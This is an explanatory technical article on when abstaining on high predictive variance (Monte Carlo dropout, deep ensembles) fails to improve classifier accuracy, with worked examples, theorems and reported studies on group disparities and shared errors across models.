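# Why abstaining on high predictive variance fails when correct and incorrect decisions have similar variance

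## What does it mean to abstain on high predictive variance?

A machine-learning model abstains when it withholds its answer on an input, usually so that a person or a fallback system can decide instead. Researchers studied this idea long before deep learning, under the names selective prediction and prediction with a reject option. The usual starting point is C. K. Chow's 1970 analysis of when a classifier should reject an input. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) surveys the field and lists medical diagnosis and credit scoring among the uses where giving no answer can be better than giving a wrong one.

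A model that abstains needs a score for deciding which answers to withhold. One popular choice is predictive variance, which measures how much the predictions for a single input differ across several versions or randomised runs of the model. For an input $x$, the system computes the variance $v(x)$ of these predictions and withholds the model's decision only if $v(x)$ is above a threshold $t$. Disagreement is evidence of error because when five versions of a classifier give five different answers, at least four of them are wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct, since all five versions can make the same mistake.

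### How to obtain the variance

An ordinary trained network always gives the same output for the same input, so repeated predictions on that input have no variance to measure until someone adds a source of variation.

The way to estimate predictive variance that takes the least computation is Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network at each training step to reduce overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on after training, run the same input through the network many times with different random units switched off, and collect the outputs. They proved that this approximates Bayesian inference in a certain probabilistic model, and pointed out that any network already trained with dropout can supply the estimates without modification. They also suggested a form of abstention,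 in which a post office that sorts letters by zip code might pass the uncertain ones to a human.

A deep ensemble replaces the random runs with separate networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different data order, and average their predictions. They use five networks by default, so training takes five times as much computation as training one.

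A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set of weights. Each draw from that distribution is a complete network, and the draws give different predictions wherever the training data leave the weights undetermined. The exact distribution can be computed only for the simplest networks, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) explain in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, so practitioners either fit a simpler distribution to it or draw approximate samples by Markov chain methods.

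All three methods end with $M$ predictions for one input. For a classifier, let $p_m(x)$ be the probability that pass $m$ assigns to the class the model finally predicts, the one with the highest average probability. Then

$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(x), \qquad v(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(p_m(x)-\bar p(x)\bigr)^2 .$$

Here is an invented example with two classes, three inputs and five passes. The last column is the entropy of the averaged prediction.

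| Input | Probability of the predicted class in passes 1 to 5 | Mean | Variance | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.60, 0.85, 0.40, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.037 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.72, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71, 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.0002 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.986 | 0.00002 | 0.07 |

For input A the deviations from the mean are 0.25, −0.10, 0.15, −0.30 and 0. Their squares add up to 0.185, and dividing by five gives 0.037. With a threshold of 0.01 the system withholds its answer on A and answers on B and C. (Five passes make a noisy estimate. Studies that abstain on dropout variance often use 100.)

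With more than two classes, "the variance" is ambiguous. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses the variance for the most probable class only, as in the formula above. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) averages the variances of all the classes. With two classes, both definitions give the same value because the two probabilities sum to one, so they have the same variance.

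The size of the variance also depends on the method that produced it. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the dropout rate controls both the size of the variance and how strongly dropout regularises the network. A threshold of 0.01 is therefore meaningful only for a particular model and its dropout settings.

A regression model predicts a number, and the variance is that of the predicted number. In the ensembles of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues each member outputs both a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$ of its own, and the variance of the combined prediction is

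$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2(x) \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\bigl(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\bigr)^2 .$$

If two ensemble members predict 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1, the total variance is 1 + 4 = 5. A common shortcut drops the first term and uses only the spread of the members' point predictions. On a small synthetic problem with 20 training points, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this shortcut performed worse than learning the variance. Gal and Ghahramani's dropout version includes a noise term, but the term is the same for every input, so it cannot change which inputs have the highest variance.

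### Coverage, selective accuracy and the threshold

Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers. Selective accuracy is its accuracy on those inputs, and selective risk is its error rate on them. Suppose a model would get 840 of 1,000 inputs right if it answered them all, a full-coverage accuracy of 84%. With some threshold, it answers 800 and gets 720 right, so its coverage is 80%, its selective accuracy is 90% and its selective risk is 10%. It would also have got 120 of the 200 withheld inputs right, which selective accuracy doesn't take into account.

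Lowering the threshold lowers coverage. Plotting selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves gives the risk-coverage curve, the standard way to show how well a score works for abstention. To reach a target coverage, practitioners usually compute the score on held-out data and set the threshold at the matching percentile, so 80% coverage uses the 80th percentile of the variance. Ruggieri and Pugnana warn against using the training data for this because the score may be overfitted there.

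The curve depends only on how the score ranks the inputs, a point *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) makes about selective prediction generally. Replacing the variance with its square root, the standard deviation $s$ for the predicted class, therefore leaves the curve unchanged, as does using $1/s$ as a confidence score, which *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) does. The error-detection AUROC summarises the ranking as the probability that a random wrong decision has higher variance than a random correct one. A value of 0.5 means the variance carries no signal, and a value below 0.5 means the signal is reversed.

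### Variance, top-class probability and entropy

Many studies of abstention use a score other than variance, and some compute it from the same dropout passes. The two most important alternatives are top-class probability and entropy. Top-class probability is the largest class probability in the prediction, and the model abstains when it is low. "Softmax response" usually means this score computed from a single ordinary pass. Entropy, $-\sum_c \bar p_c \log \bar p_c$, is high when the prediction spreads its probability over several classes, and the model then abstains.

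Top-class probability and entropy depend only on the average when they are computed from averaged passes. Inputs A and B in the table have the same average, so any threshold on either score treats them the same, even though their variances differ by a factor of 185. With two classes, the two scores also always rank inputs identically, because both depend only on how far the predicted probability is from 0.5, as Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje (2018) observe in *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance*.

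The original argument for measuring the spread was that a single pass can be misleading. Gal and Ghahramani gave a digit classifier a handwritten 1 in twelve successive rotations and ran 100 dropout passes on each. The network classified two of the rotated images as a 5. A single pass could give that class a very high probability even though the outputs of the 100 passes varied widely. For classification, however, they suggested entropy and the variation ratio (the share of passes that disagree with the most common answer). Variance came into use for classifiers through later work.

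So readers can't tell from the label "Monte Carlo dropout" in a results table which score a study used. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), it means the largest averaged probability. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of brain-tumour scans, uses entropy to decide when to defer and reports accuracy of about 98% at 95% coverage. That result is evidence about entropy, not variance. Geifman and El-Yaniv used variance, as did *SelectiveNet* (2019).

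The choice between dropout variance and top-class probability matters much more on some datasets than on others. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, *SelectiveNet* reports an error rate of 6.79% at full coverage. At 90% coverage, the error rate fell to 2.92% with dropout variance and 2.89% with top-class probability. Geifman and El-Yaniv also found that the two performed almost identically on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. But on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, they found that the error rate at 60% coverage was 10% with top-class probability and more than 20% with dropout variance.

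### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Inputs A and B differ in their type of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome. For example, a blurred digit that could be a 1 or a 7 stays ambiguous however much data the model is trained on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data can reduce it.

For a classifier the law of total variance separates the two. Code the outcome as 1 if the predicted class is correct and 0 if not. Under the averaged prediction its variance is $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, and this splits exactly:

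$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(1-p_m) + v(x).$$

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part and $v(x)$ is the epistemic part. The total of 0.21 splits into 0.173 + 0.037 for input A and 0.2098 + 0.0002 for input B. If the averaged probabilities are accurate, the model is wrong three times in ten on both inputs like A and inputs like B, but under the variance rule it abstains on inputs like A and answers on inputs like B.

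Smith and Gal relate the variance to mutual information, a more principled measure of epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate passes. The class-averaged variance is, up to a constant factor, the first term in a series expansion of mutual information. They offer this as a reason why such an ad hoc score works fairly well in practice.

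The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not fully settled. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either, depending on the choice of model or input features. *Position* (2025), on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a case where definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. The evidence has ruled out all but two models, and those two flatly contradict each other. Epistemic uncertainty is then close to zero if it means the number of models still possible, but at its maximum if it means disagreement, which is the definition that predictive variance fits.

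### A case where the rule works

Knowledge tracing means predicting from a student's earlier answers whether they will answer the next question correctly. Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Defer*, tested abstention on records from Eedi, an online mathematics platform. They trained three models, one recurrent and two based on attention, and evaluated them on 149,278 responses from 1,493 students whose data was not used in training. They ran 100 dropout passes for each prediction and ranked the predictions by variance.

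With no cases deferred, the three models were right on 72.2% to 72.4% of responses. Deferring the 20% of cases with the highest variance to a teacher raised accuracy by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points, depending on the model, with a margin of error of 0.13 points. The error rate among deferred cases was 1.45 to 1.60 times that among the rest. Deferred cases also had the higher error rate within every quarter of the questions by difficulty, most clearly among the hardest, which suggests that the variance does more than pick out hard questions. A simpler score, from a standard psychometric model of student ability and question difficulty, improved AUC, a measure of how well the predictions separate correct from incorrect student answers, by only about a fifth as much as the variance did.

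This is good evidence that dropout variance can help predict errors, but the effect is modest. The published figures imply that the models were wrong on roughly 37% to 40% of the deferred cases, so about six in ten of the predictions sent to a teacher were right. More than 70% of all errors stayed among the answered cases, compared with the 80% that would have stayed if a random fifth had been deferred. The experiment used one dataset and one random seed, and Mitton and colleagues did not compare variance with the models' calibrated top-class probability, which would have been a harder test.

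### The assumption behind the rule

Geifman and El-Yaniv define an ideal abstention score as one that ranks every wrong decision as less trustworthy than every correct one, and they note that nobody can expect to have such a score. Their procedure for choosing a threshold works on any score, good or bad, as does taking a percentile of the scores on held-out data. An engineer can therefore always find the variance threshold that gives 80% coverage, but this doesn't show that the withheld 20% contains more than its share of errors.

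There is also a theoretical reason for caution. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known result that the best score for minimising selective risk is the total expected loss on each input, both aleatoric and epistemic. The variance of the predictions estimates only the epistemic part. It can replace the total when both rank inputs in roughly the same order, but inputs A and B show that they don't always do so.

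Other work tests the ordering experimentally. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, fit a probability distribution to the outputs of an ensemble, abstain where its total variance is high, and report that this variance orders inputs well enough to be useful on their datasets. Every such system relies on the empirical assumption that, for its model and data, wrong decisions tend to have higher variance than correct ones.

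## When does abstaining raise accuracy, leave it unchanged or lower it?

Let $p$ be a model's full-coverage accuracy. For a given variance threshold, let $F_c$ be the share of its correct decisions that fall below the threshold and $F_w$ the share of its wrong decisions that do. The model answers only below the threshold, so correct answers make up $pF_c$ of all inputs and wrong answers make up $(1-p)F_w$. Coverage is the sum of the two, and selective accuracy is

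$$A = \frac{pF_c}{pF_c+(1-p)F_w}.$$

Subtracting $p$ gives the change in accuracy that abstaining brings:

$$A-p=\frac{p(1-p)(F_c-F_w)}{pF_c+(1-p)F_w}.$$

The denominator is coverage, which is positive, and $p(1-p)$ is positive unless the model is always right or always wrong. So the sign of the change in accuracy depends only on $F_c-F_w$. Accuracy rises if the threshold keeps a larger share of the correct decisions than of the wrong ones, and falls if it keeps a smaller share. Under complete overlap, $F_c$ equals $F_w$ at every threshold, so abstaining leaves accuracy at $p$ and only reduces coverage, just as withholding answers at random would.

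### A worked example

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 inputs right and 200 wrong. The logarithm of its predictive variance is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both groups, with mean 0 for correct decisions and mean $d$ for wrong ones. The system abstains when the log-variance is above 1. Since 84.1% of the correct decisions fall below that threshold, the system gives 673 correct answers and withholds 127, and changing $d$ affects only the number of wrong answers it gives.

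| $d$ | Wrong answers let through | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 70.5% | 95.5% |
| 0.5 | 138 | 81.1% | 83.0% |
| 0 | 168 | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| −0.5 | 187 | 86.0% | 78.3% |

(The error-detection AUROC goes from 0.92 in the top row to 0.36 in the bottom one.)

The row for $d=0.5$ is probably the most worrying in practice. Wrong decisions have a typical variance 1.65 times that of correct ones, a difference that any standard significance test would detect with 1,000 inputs. Yet the system withholds 127 correct answers to avoid 62 wrong ones, and accuracy rises by only three percentage points. The knowledge-tracing models gained a similar amount at about the same coverage.

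Full-coverage accuracy matters as much as separation. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds:

$$\frac{A}{1-A}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{F_c}{F_w}.$$

The threshold multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $F_c/F_w$, which is 5.3 when $d=2$. A model with $p=0.8$ starts at 4 to 1 and ends at about 21 to 1. A model with $p=0.4$ and the same two variance distributions starts at 2 to 3 and ends at 3.5 to 1, or 78% accuracy at 43% coverage. Reaching 95% accuracy would require a much lower threshold, at a log-variance of about −0.16, and the model would then answer only 18% of inputs. Good separation therefore doesn't guarantee that a system meets an accuracy target at a useful coverage.

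### Chow's rule

Under Chow's rule, if the loss from a wrong answer is 1, the system should abstain when its probability of error exceeds the loss from abstaining. If passing a case to a person causes a fifth of the loss of an error, the system should answer only when its probability of error is below 20%. With two classes, this means one class must have a probability above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision is the same whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

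The same rule solves other versions of the problem. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, considered three goals: the lowest total cost, the highest coverage within a limit on selective risk, and the lowest selective risk at a minimum coverage. They proved that the best strategy for each goal is to rank inputs by probability of error and abstain on those with the highest, with at most a random choice among inputs exactly at the threshold. This holds for any fixed classifier, including a poor one. Franc and colleagues call a score $s$ proper if, for every pair of inputs, a lower probability of error implies a lower $s$. A proper score can replace the probability of error in the ranking.

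Predictive variance is not proper in general. Input B from the earlier example had an average probability of 0.70 and a variance of 0.0002. Suppose the five passes on another input, D, give 0.95, 0.65, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.80, for an average of 0.80 and a variance of 0.013. If the averages are accurate, the model is wrong 30% of the time on inputs like B and 20% of the time on inputs like D. With a variance threshold of 0.01, the model abstains on D and answers B.

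No real score orders every pair correctly, so a weaker condition is more useful. Let $r(v)$ be the error rate among all inputs with variance $v$. A system that uses only the variance does best to abstain wherever $r(v)$ exceeds the penalty for abstaining. A single threshold on $v$ can implement this rule, whatever the penalty, only if $r(v)$ never falls as $v$ rises.

The worked example meets this condition when $d$ is positive. At $d=2$, the error rate reaches exactly 20% at a log-variance of 1, so the threshold in the table is the one Chow's rule gives for an abstention penalty of 0.2. At $d=0$, the error rate is 20% at every variance, so Chow's rule means answering every case if the penalty is above 0.2 and abstaining on every case if it is below. At $d=-0.5$, the error rate falls as variance rises, and following the rule would mean withholding the low-variance decisions.

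*ShiftGuard* (2026) gives figures that allow a check of this condition on real data, though for entropy and not variance. The classifier got 708 of 10,000 test images wrong. Counting errors by band, from the most trusted images to the least, gives these error rates:

| Images, ranked by entropy | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Most trusted 5,000 | 8 | 0.2% |
| Next 2,000 | 35 | 1.8% |
| Next 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% |
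| Next 1,000 | 183 | 18.3% |
| Least trusted 1,000 | 427 | 42.7% |

The error rate rises with each band, so one threshold is enough. Abstaining on half of the images would raise accuracy from 92.9% to 99.8%.

In regression there is a setting where thresholding a variance is exactly right. Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, proved that under squared error the optimal system predicts the expected outcome and abstains when the variance of the outcome given the input, $\sigma^2(x)$, is above the cost of abstaining. For an outcome coded 0 or 1 this is equivalent to Chow's rule. But $\sigma^2(x)$ is aleatoric uncertainty, not disagreement between versions of a model. A real predictor $f$ differs from the true expected outcome $f^*$, and its expected squared error is

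$$\sigma^2(x)+\bigl(f(x)-f^*(x)\bigr)^2.$$

Disagreement between ensemble members at best approximates the second term. The theorem therefore supports ensembles whose members learn the noise variance more than those that use only the spread of the predictions.

Chow's rule also assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

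### Errors at both very low and very high variance

Abstaining above a variance threshold can raise accuracy at one threshold and lower it at another. Suppose the 800 correct decisions still have a mean log-variance of 0, but 100 of the wrong ones have a mean of 2 and the other 100 a mean of −2. The error rate is then about 48% at a log-variance of −2, 3% at 0 and 48% at 2.

| Threshold on log-variance | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
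|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 78.9% | 85.3% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| −1 | 21.1% | 60.1% |

Lowering the threshold to 1 removes most of the high-variance errors. Lowering it further mostly removes correct decisions, until low-variance errors make up two-fifths of the decisions left. An engineer who responded to disappointing accuracy by tightening the threshold further would therefore lower accuracy. Correct and wrong decisions have the same average log-variance, 0, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5, so neither the averages nor the AUROC would reveal this pattern. Answering only when the log-variance is between −1 and 1 would give 94.6% accuracy at 58% coverage, but few engineers would think to withhold the decisions with the lowest variance.

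Abstaining can lower accuracy in real classifiers. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, examined 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers with scores computed from a single pass. One of them, EfficientNet-V2-XL, is accurate overall, but when it abstains on low top-class probability, its selective risk never drops below 5% at any coverage. At low coverage, the risk rises as the model answers fewer inputs, so its most confident predictions are wrong more often than those ranked just below them. The problem was the score rather than the predictions, because when Cattelan and Silva rescaled the model's raw outputs before computing the score, without retraining, the same predictions reached a 2% error rate at 55.3% coverage. The experiment did not include variance, but the formula for $A$ applies to any score, so tightening a variance threshold can lower accuracy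 in the same way.

### Margins and the monotonicity theorem

When does tightening a threshold help all the way down, and when does it hurt all the way down? Jones, Sagawa and colleagues answer this for an important class of distributions in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They combine the two distributions into one by defining the margin of a decision, which is the model's confidence if the decision is correct and minus its confidence if it is wrong. Confident errors therefore lie far to the left, confident correct decisions far to the right, and hesitant decisions near zero. With a confidence threshold $\tau$ the model abstains on margins between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the margin, selective accuracy is

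$$A_F(\tau)=\frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau)+1-F(\tau)}.$$

This is the earlier formula in different notation, with $1-F(\tau)$ in place of $pF_c$ and $F(-\tau)$ in place of $(1-p)F_w$.

The theorem requires the distribution to be left-log-concave, which Jones and colleagues define as the logarithm of $F$ being concave everywhere to the left of the mean. Roughly, this means the left tail thins out at least as fast as an exponential. Normal and uniform distributions meet this condition, as does an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same spread, even when it has two peaks.

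The theorem states that if a margin distribution is symmetric about its mean and left-log-concave, selective accuracy rises steadily with the threshold when full-coverage accuracy is at least 50%, and falls steadily when it is below 50%. Conversely, a symmetric distribution must be left-log-concave if selective accuracy rises steadily for every shifted copy of it that has at least 50% accuracy at full coverage.

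The proof is short. Let $f$ be the density of the margin. Raising the threshold slightly removes wrong answers at the rate $f(-\tau)$ and correct answers at the rate $f(\tau)$. Accuracy rises when the wrong answers shrink faster in proportion to the number remaining:

$$\frac{f(-\tau)}{F(-\tau)}\;\ge\;\frac{f(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)}.$$

The right-hand side equals $f/F$ at $2\mu-\tau$ by symmetry about the mean $\mu$, so the inequality compares this ratio at $-\tau$ and $2\mu-\tau$. Left-log-concavity means that the ratio never decreases as one moves left. If full-coverage accuracy is at least 50%, then $\mu\ge 0$ and $-\tau$ is the point further left, so accuracy rises. Small thresholds, where $2\mu-\tau$ is to the right of the mean, need one extra step. If full-coverage accuracy is below 50%, $-\tau$ is the point further right and the inequality reverses.

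Abstaining can raise overall accuracy while lowering accuracy on a minority group. In an invented population, nine-tenths of the inputs have margins with mean 1 and one-tenth have margins with mean −0.5, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. At full coverage, the model is right on 84.1% of the majority, 30.9% of the minority and 78.8% of all inputs. Abstaining with a threshold of 1 raises overall accuracy to 89.9% but lowers accuracy on the minority to 17.8%.

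This result depends on the assumption that the margins are symmetric. A symmetric distribution centred below zero extends further to the left of zero than to the right, so wrong decisions have higher confidence than correct ones. The model with $p=0.4$ above was also wrong more often than right, but its margins are not symmetric in this way, and abstaining raised its accuracy. Accuracy below 50% in some group is therefore a reason to look for reversal there, but it doesn't prove it.

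The theorem applies to more than one kind of confidence score. Only the ranking of the inputs matters, so the confidence can be rescaled by any strictly increasing function, the same for correct and wrong decisions, that gives the margins the shape the theorem requires. Jones and colleagues also extended the theorem to skewed distributions, but only where the skew pushes in the same direction as the accuracy.

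### What happened on five datasets

Jones and colleagues tested abstention on five datasets in which earlier work had found spurious correlations, where a feature usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. They divided each dataset into groups by label and spurious feature, and focused mainly on the group with the lowest full-coverage accuracy, which is usually one where the correlation fails.

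| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature | Usual worst group | Its accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 202,599 photos | Blond hair or not | Gender | Blond men | Falls |
| Waterbirds, 11,788 photos | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Waterbirds on land | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device, 156,848 X-rays | Fluid around the lung | Support device in the image | Fluid but no device | Mixed |
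| CivilComments, 448,000 comments | Toxic or not | Mention of Christianity | Toxic comments mentioning it | Mixed |
| MultiNLI, 412,349 sentence pairs | Whether one sentence implies the other | Negation words | Neutral pairs with negation | Rises slowly |

In the main experiments, the models abstained when their top-class probability was low. As coverage fell, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy dropped for blond men, the worst group on CelebA. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos show blond men. At full coverage the model was right on fewer than half of them, and the more confident it was about one of them, the more likely it was to be wrong. This agrees with the theorem. On MultiNLI, abstention helped every group, but unequally. Going from full coverage to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

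The theorem does not cover Waterbirds or CheXpert-device. Their worst groups have full-coverage accuracies above 50%, but an excess of confident errors skews the margins to the left, and accuracy rises and then falls as the model abstains more. Jones and colleagues do not establish which distributions produce such curves.

"Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups" repeats its experiments with dropout variance, which makes it some of the most direct evidence on abstaining when variance is high. As with top-class probability, average accuracy rose on every dataset, while worst-group accuracy tended to fall on CelebA, failed to rise consistently on Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, and rose slowly on MultiNLI. Variance did slightly worse than top-class probability, with a more marked drop on Waterbirds and much smaller gains on CheXpert-device. The variance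 came from only ten passes, and for the image models dropout was active only in the final layer, so a better estimate might have closed that gap. A better estimate seems less likely to remove the fall in worst-group accuracy on CelebA, which also occurs with top-class probability, where there is no sampling noise.

The researchers chose these datasets because models were known to fail on some groups in them. The results therefore show that an average gain can hide a loss in a group, but not how often this happens.

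### Falling behind even when accuracy rises

A group can gain accuracy from abstention and still get less than its share of the improvement. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compare each system with a hypothetical reference system that gives the same total numbers of correct and wrong answers but spreads its abstentions without regard to group. The formula for $A$ gives the reference's accuracy on a group, using the group's own full-coverage accuracy as $p$ and the whole population's $F_c$ and $F_w$. If the population has the distributions from the $d=2$ example, the reference reaches 78% accuracy on a group whose full-coverage accuracy is 40%.

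On the worst groups the real systems fell well short of this reference. Matching it turns out to be difficult. If every group has a full-coverage accuracy above 50%, the worst group can keep up at all thresholds only if

$$\frac{f_{\text{others}}(0)}{f_{\text{worst}}(0)}\le\frac{1-A_{\text{others}}(0)}{1-A_{\text{worst}}(0)},$$

where $f(0)$ is the density of margins at zero, the first decisions that the system withholds. With accuracies of 90% and 60% the right-hand side is 0.25, so the worst group would need hesitant decisions at four times the density of the others. If the two margin distributions are log-concave and have the same shape, one merely shifted relative to the other, the worst group never does better than the reference at any threshold. The margins on CheXpert-device look roughly like this. Training the model for similar accuracy in every group largely closed the gap in their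 experiments.

### Later work on groups

*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (Shah, Bu and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem in regression, with predicted variance as the score. On a dataset of medical expenses, as the model abstained more, error fell for women, who were the majority, but rose for men. The curves are rough because the test set held only about 200 people. On a second dataset, about crime, error fell for both groups.

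Their synthetic example isolates one cause. Two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, predict the outcome equally well on average in both groups, but the noise variance is $0.1X_1+0.15X_2$ for the 90% majority and $0.1X_1+0.15(1-X_2)$ for the minority. A model trained without group labels learns a variance of $0.1X_1+0.12X_2+0.015$, which is close to the majority's. When $X_2$ is near 0, the learned variance is low but the minority's noise is highest. Abstaining on high variance then keeps the minority cases with the largest errors, even though the learned variance is correct for the population as a whole. Shah and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if the model uses features for which the mean and variance of the outcome are the same in every group. In the synthetic example, basing the variance on $X_1$ alone made error fall in both groups, but overall error was slightly higher.

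Other studies find that abstention does little to even out decisions between groups. The benchmark *FairlyUncertain* (2024) reports that abstaining on high uncertainty lowered the overall error rate, but changed the gap between groups' rates of favourable predictions about as unpredictably as random abstention did. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), abstaining on uncertainty performed slightly better than a method that also rejects predictions likely to be unfair, but was less fair between demographic groups.

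Coverage can also differ between groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that confidence-based abstention disproportionately affects small subgroups, where scarce data make the model's estimates uncertain. A group's selective accuracy can then look excellent because the model rarely answers for its members. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), a study of abstention in vision-language models, therefore applies one threshold to every group and reports both the worst group's error rate and the difference between overall coverage and that of the least-covered group. It gives no error rate for groups in which the model answered for fewer than 25 images.

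## Why can wrong decisions have low variance even on familiar data?

Unfamiliar inputs are one reason the variance distributions of correct and wrong decisions overlap, but a model can also be wrong with low variance on inputs from the same source as its training data.

### Errors that all versions of the model share

Predictive variance contains no information about how far all the versions of a model are from the truth. Suppose that each of $M$ ensemble members predicts a number with a mean squared error of $\tau^2$, leaving aside noise in the outcome. A share $\rho$ of this comes from an error common to all members, and the rest is independent. On average, the variance across members and the squared error of the ensemble's prediction are then

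$$\text{variance}=\Bigl(1-\tfrac1M\Bigr)(1-\rho)\,\tau^2,\qquad \text{squared error}=\Bigl(\rho+\tfrac{1-\rho}{M}\Bigr)\tau^2 .$$

With five members and $\tau^2=1$, fully independent errors give a variance of 0.80 and a squared error of 0.20. If 90% of the error is shared, the variance falls to 0.08 and the squared error rises to 0.92.

Even when $\rho$ is high, the variance still ranks the inputs correctly if $\rho$ is the same for every input, because the variance and the squared error are then both proportional to $\tau^2$. The ranking fails when the members share more of their error on some inputs than on others. For example, an input with $\tau^2=0.4$ and no shared error has a variance of 0.32 but a squared error of only 0.08. A variance threshold of 0.2 would withhold this prediction and accept the worse one from the last case.

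*Position* makes the same argument with the classical decomposition of expected error into noise, bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging a model's predictions over all the training sets and random seeds it might have had. Regularisation causes bias even in networks flexible enough to represent the true function. Disagreement between ensemble members doesn't measure this bias.

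The paper demonstrates this on a synthetic problem with a single input $x$ between 0 and 1. The outcome is $\sin\bigl(1/(5(x+0.16)^3)\bigr)$ plus noise with variance $x^4$, so for $x$ below 0.4 the function is hard to learn but there is almost no noise. In part of this region, a deep ensemble was systematically wrong about the function, but its members made similar predictions, so the epistemic uncertainty was low.

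However, the members' learned noise variance was far too high in the same place. When a network predicts both a mean and a variance, its systematic error inflates the predicted noise variance. The total variance, which includes this noise term, can therefore still flag such a region, which is another reason not to use only the spread of the point predictions. This presumably works only for errors that already appear on the training data.

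Ensemble members also share a training set. If that set is misleading about some kind of input, changing the random seed won't reveal it. *Position* measured this effect by training models on 20 independently drawn datasets with 10 seeds each. An ordinary ensemble of ten networks understated the variance across all these models, and so did ensembles trained on resampled versions of one dataset. The paper recommends treating such estimates as lower bounds. This is a problem for abstention because the system answers when the estimate is low, even though the true variance may still be high.

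Different models often make the same errors. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 vision-language models question by question. The correlation between two models' records of right and wrong answers averaged 0.67 within a family of related models and 0.53 across families, and by one measure all 17 were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. Some of this overlap arises only because certain questions are hard for every model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

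In that test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so unanimous errors were rare and most shared errors still left some disagreement. The members of a deep ensemble, or the dropout passes of one network, have far more in common than those 15 models and so probably disagree less. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their common prediction is inaccurate.

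### A cough detector whose confident answers were worse

In *SECURE-AI*, Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report a case where abstaining sharply reduced accuracy. They took a trained network that classifies sound recordings as cough or not cough, ran 20 dropout passes on each recording and computed the entropy of the averaged prediction. Their main test set was 12,161 recordings from Coswara, a crowd-sourced collection of coughs, breathing and speech. Entropy averaged 0.451 on wrong decisions and 0.571 on correct ones. When the system answered only the lowest-entropy half of the recordings, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 60.4%. On ESC-50, a cleaner collection of environmental sounds, it fell from 97.2% to 95.3%.

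The Coswara figures imply that the half of the recordings the system answered contained 91% of the network's errors and only 39% of its correct decisions. The network was right on 96% of the recordings where the system abstained.

This test probably did not use familiar data. Solkhan and colleagues attribute the network's false alarms mainly to unfamiliar audio, though they do not name its training data. They listened to 186 of the false alarms and found that 61% were speech, mostly people reciting letters or counting.

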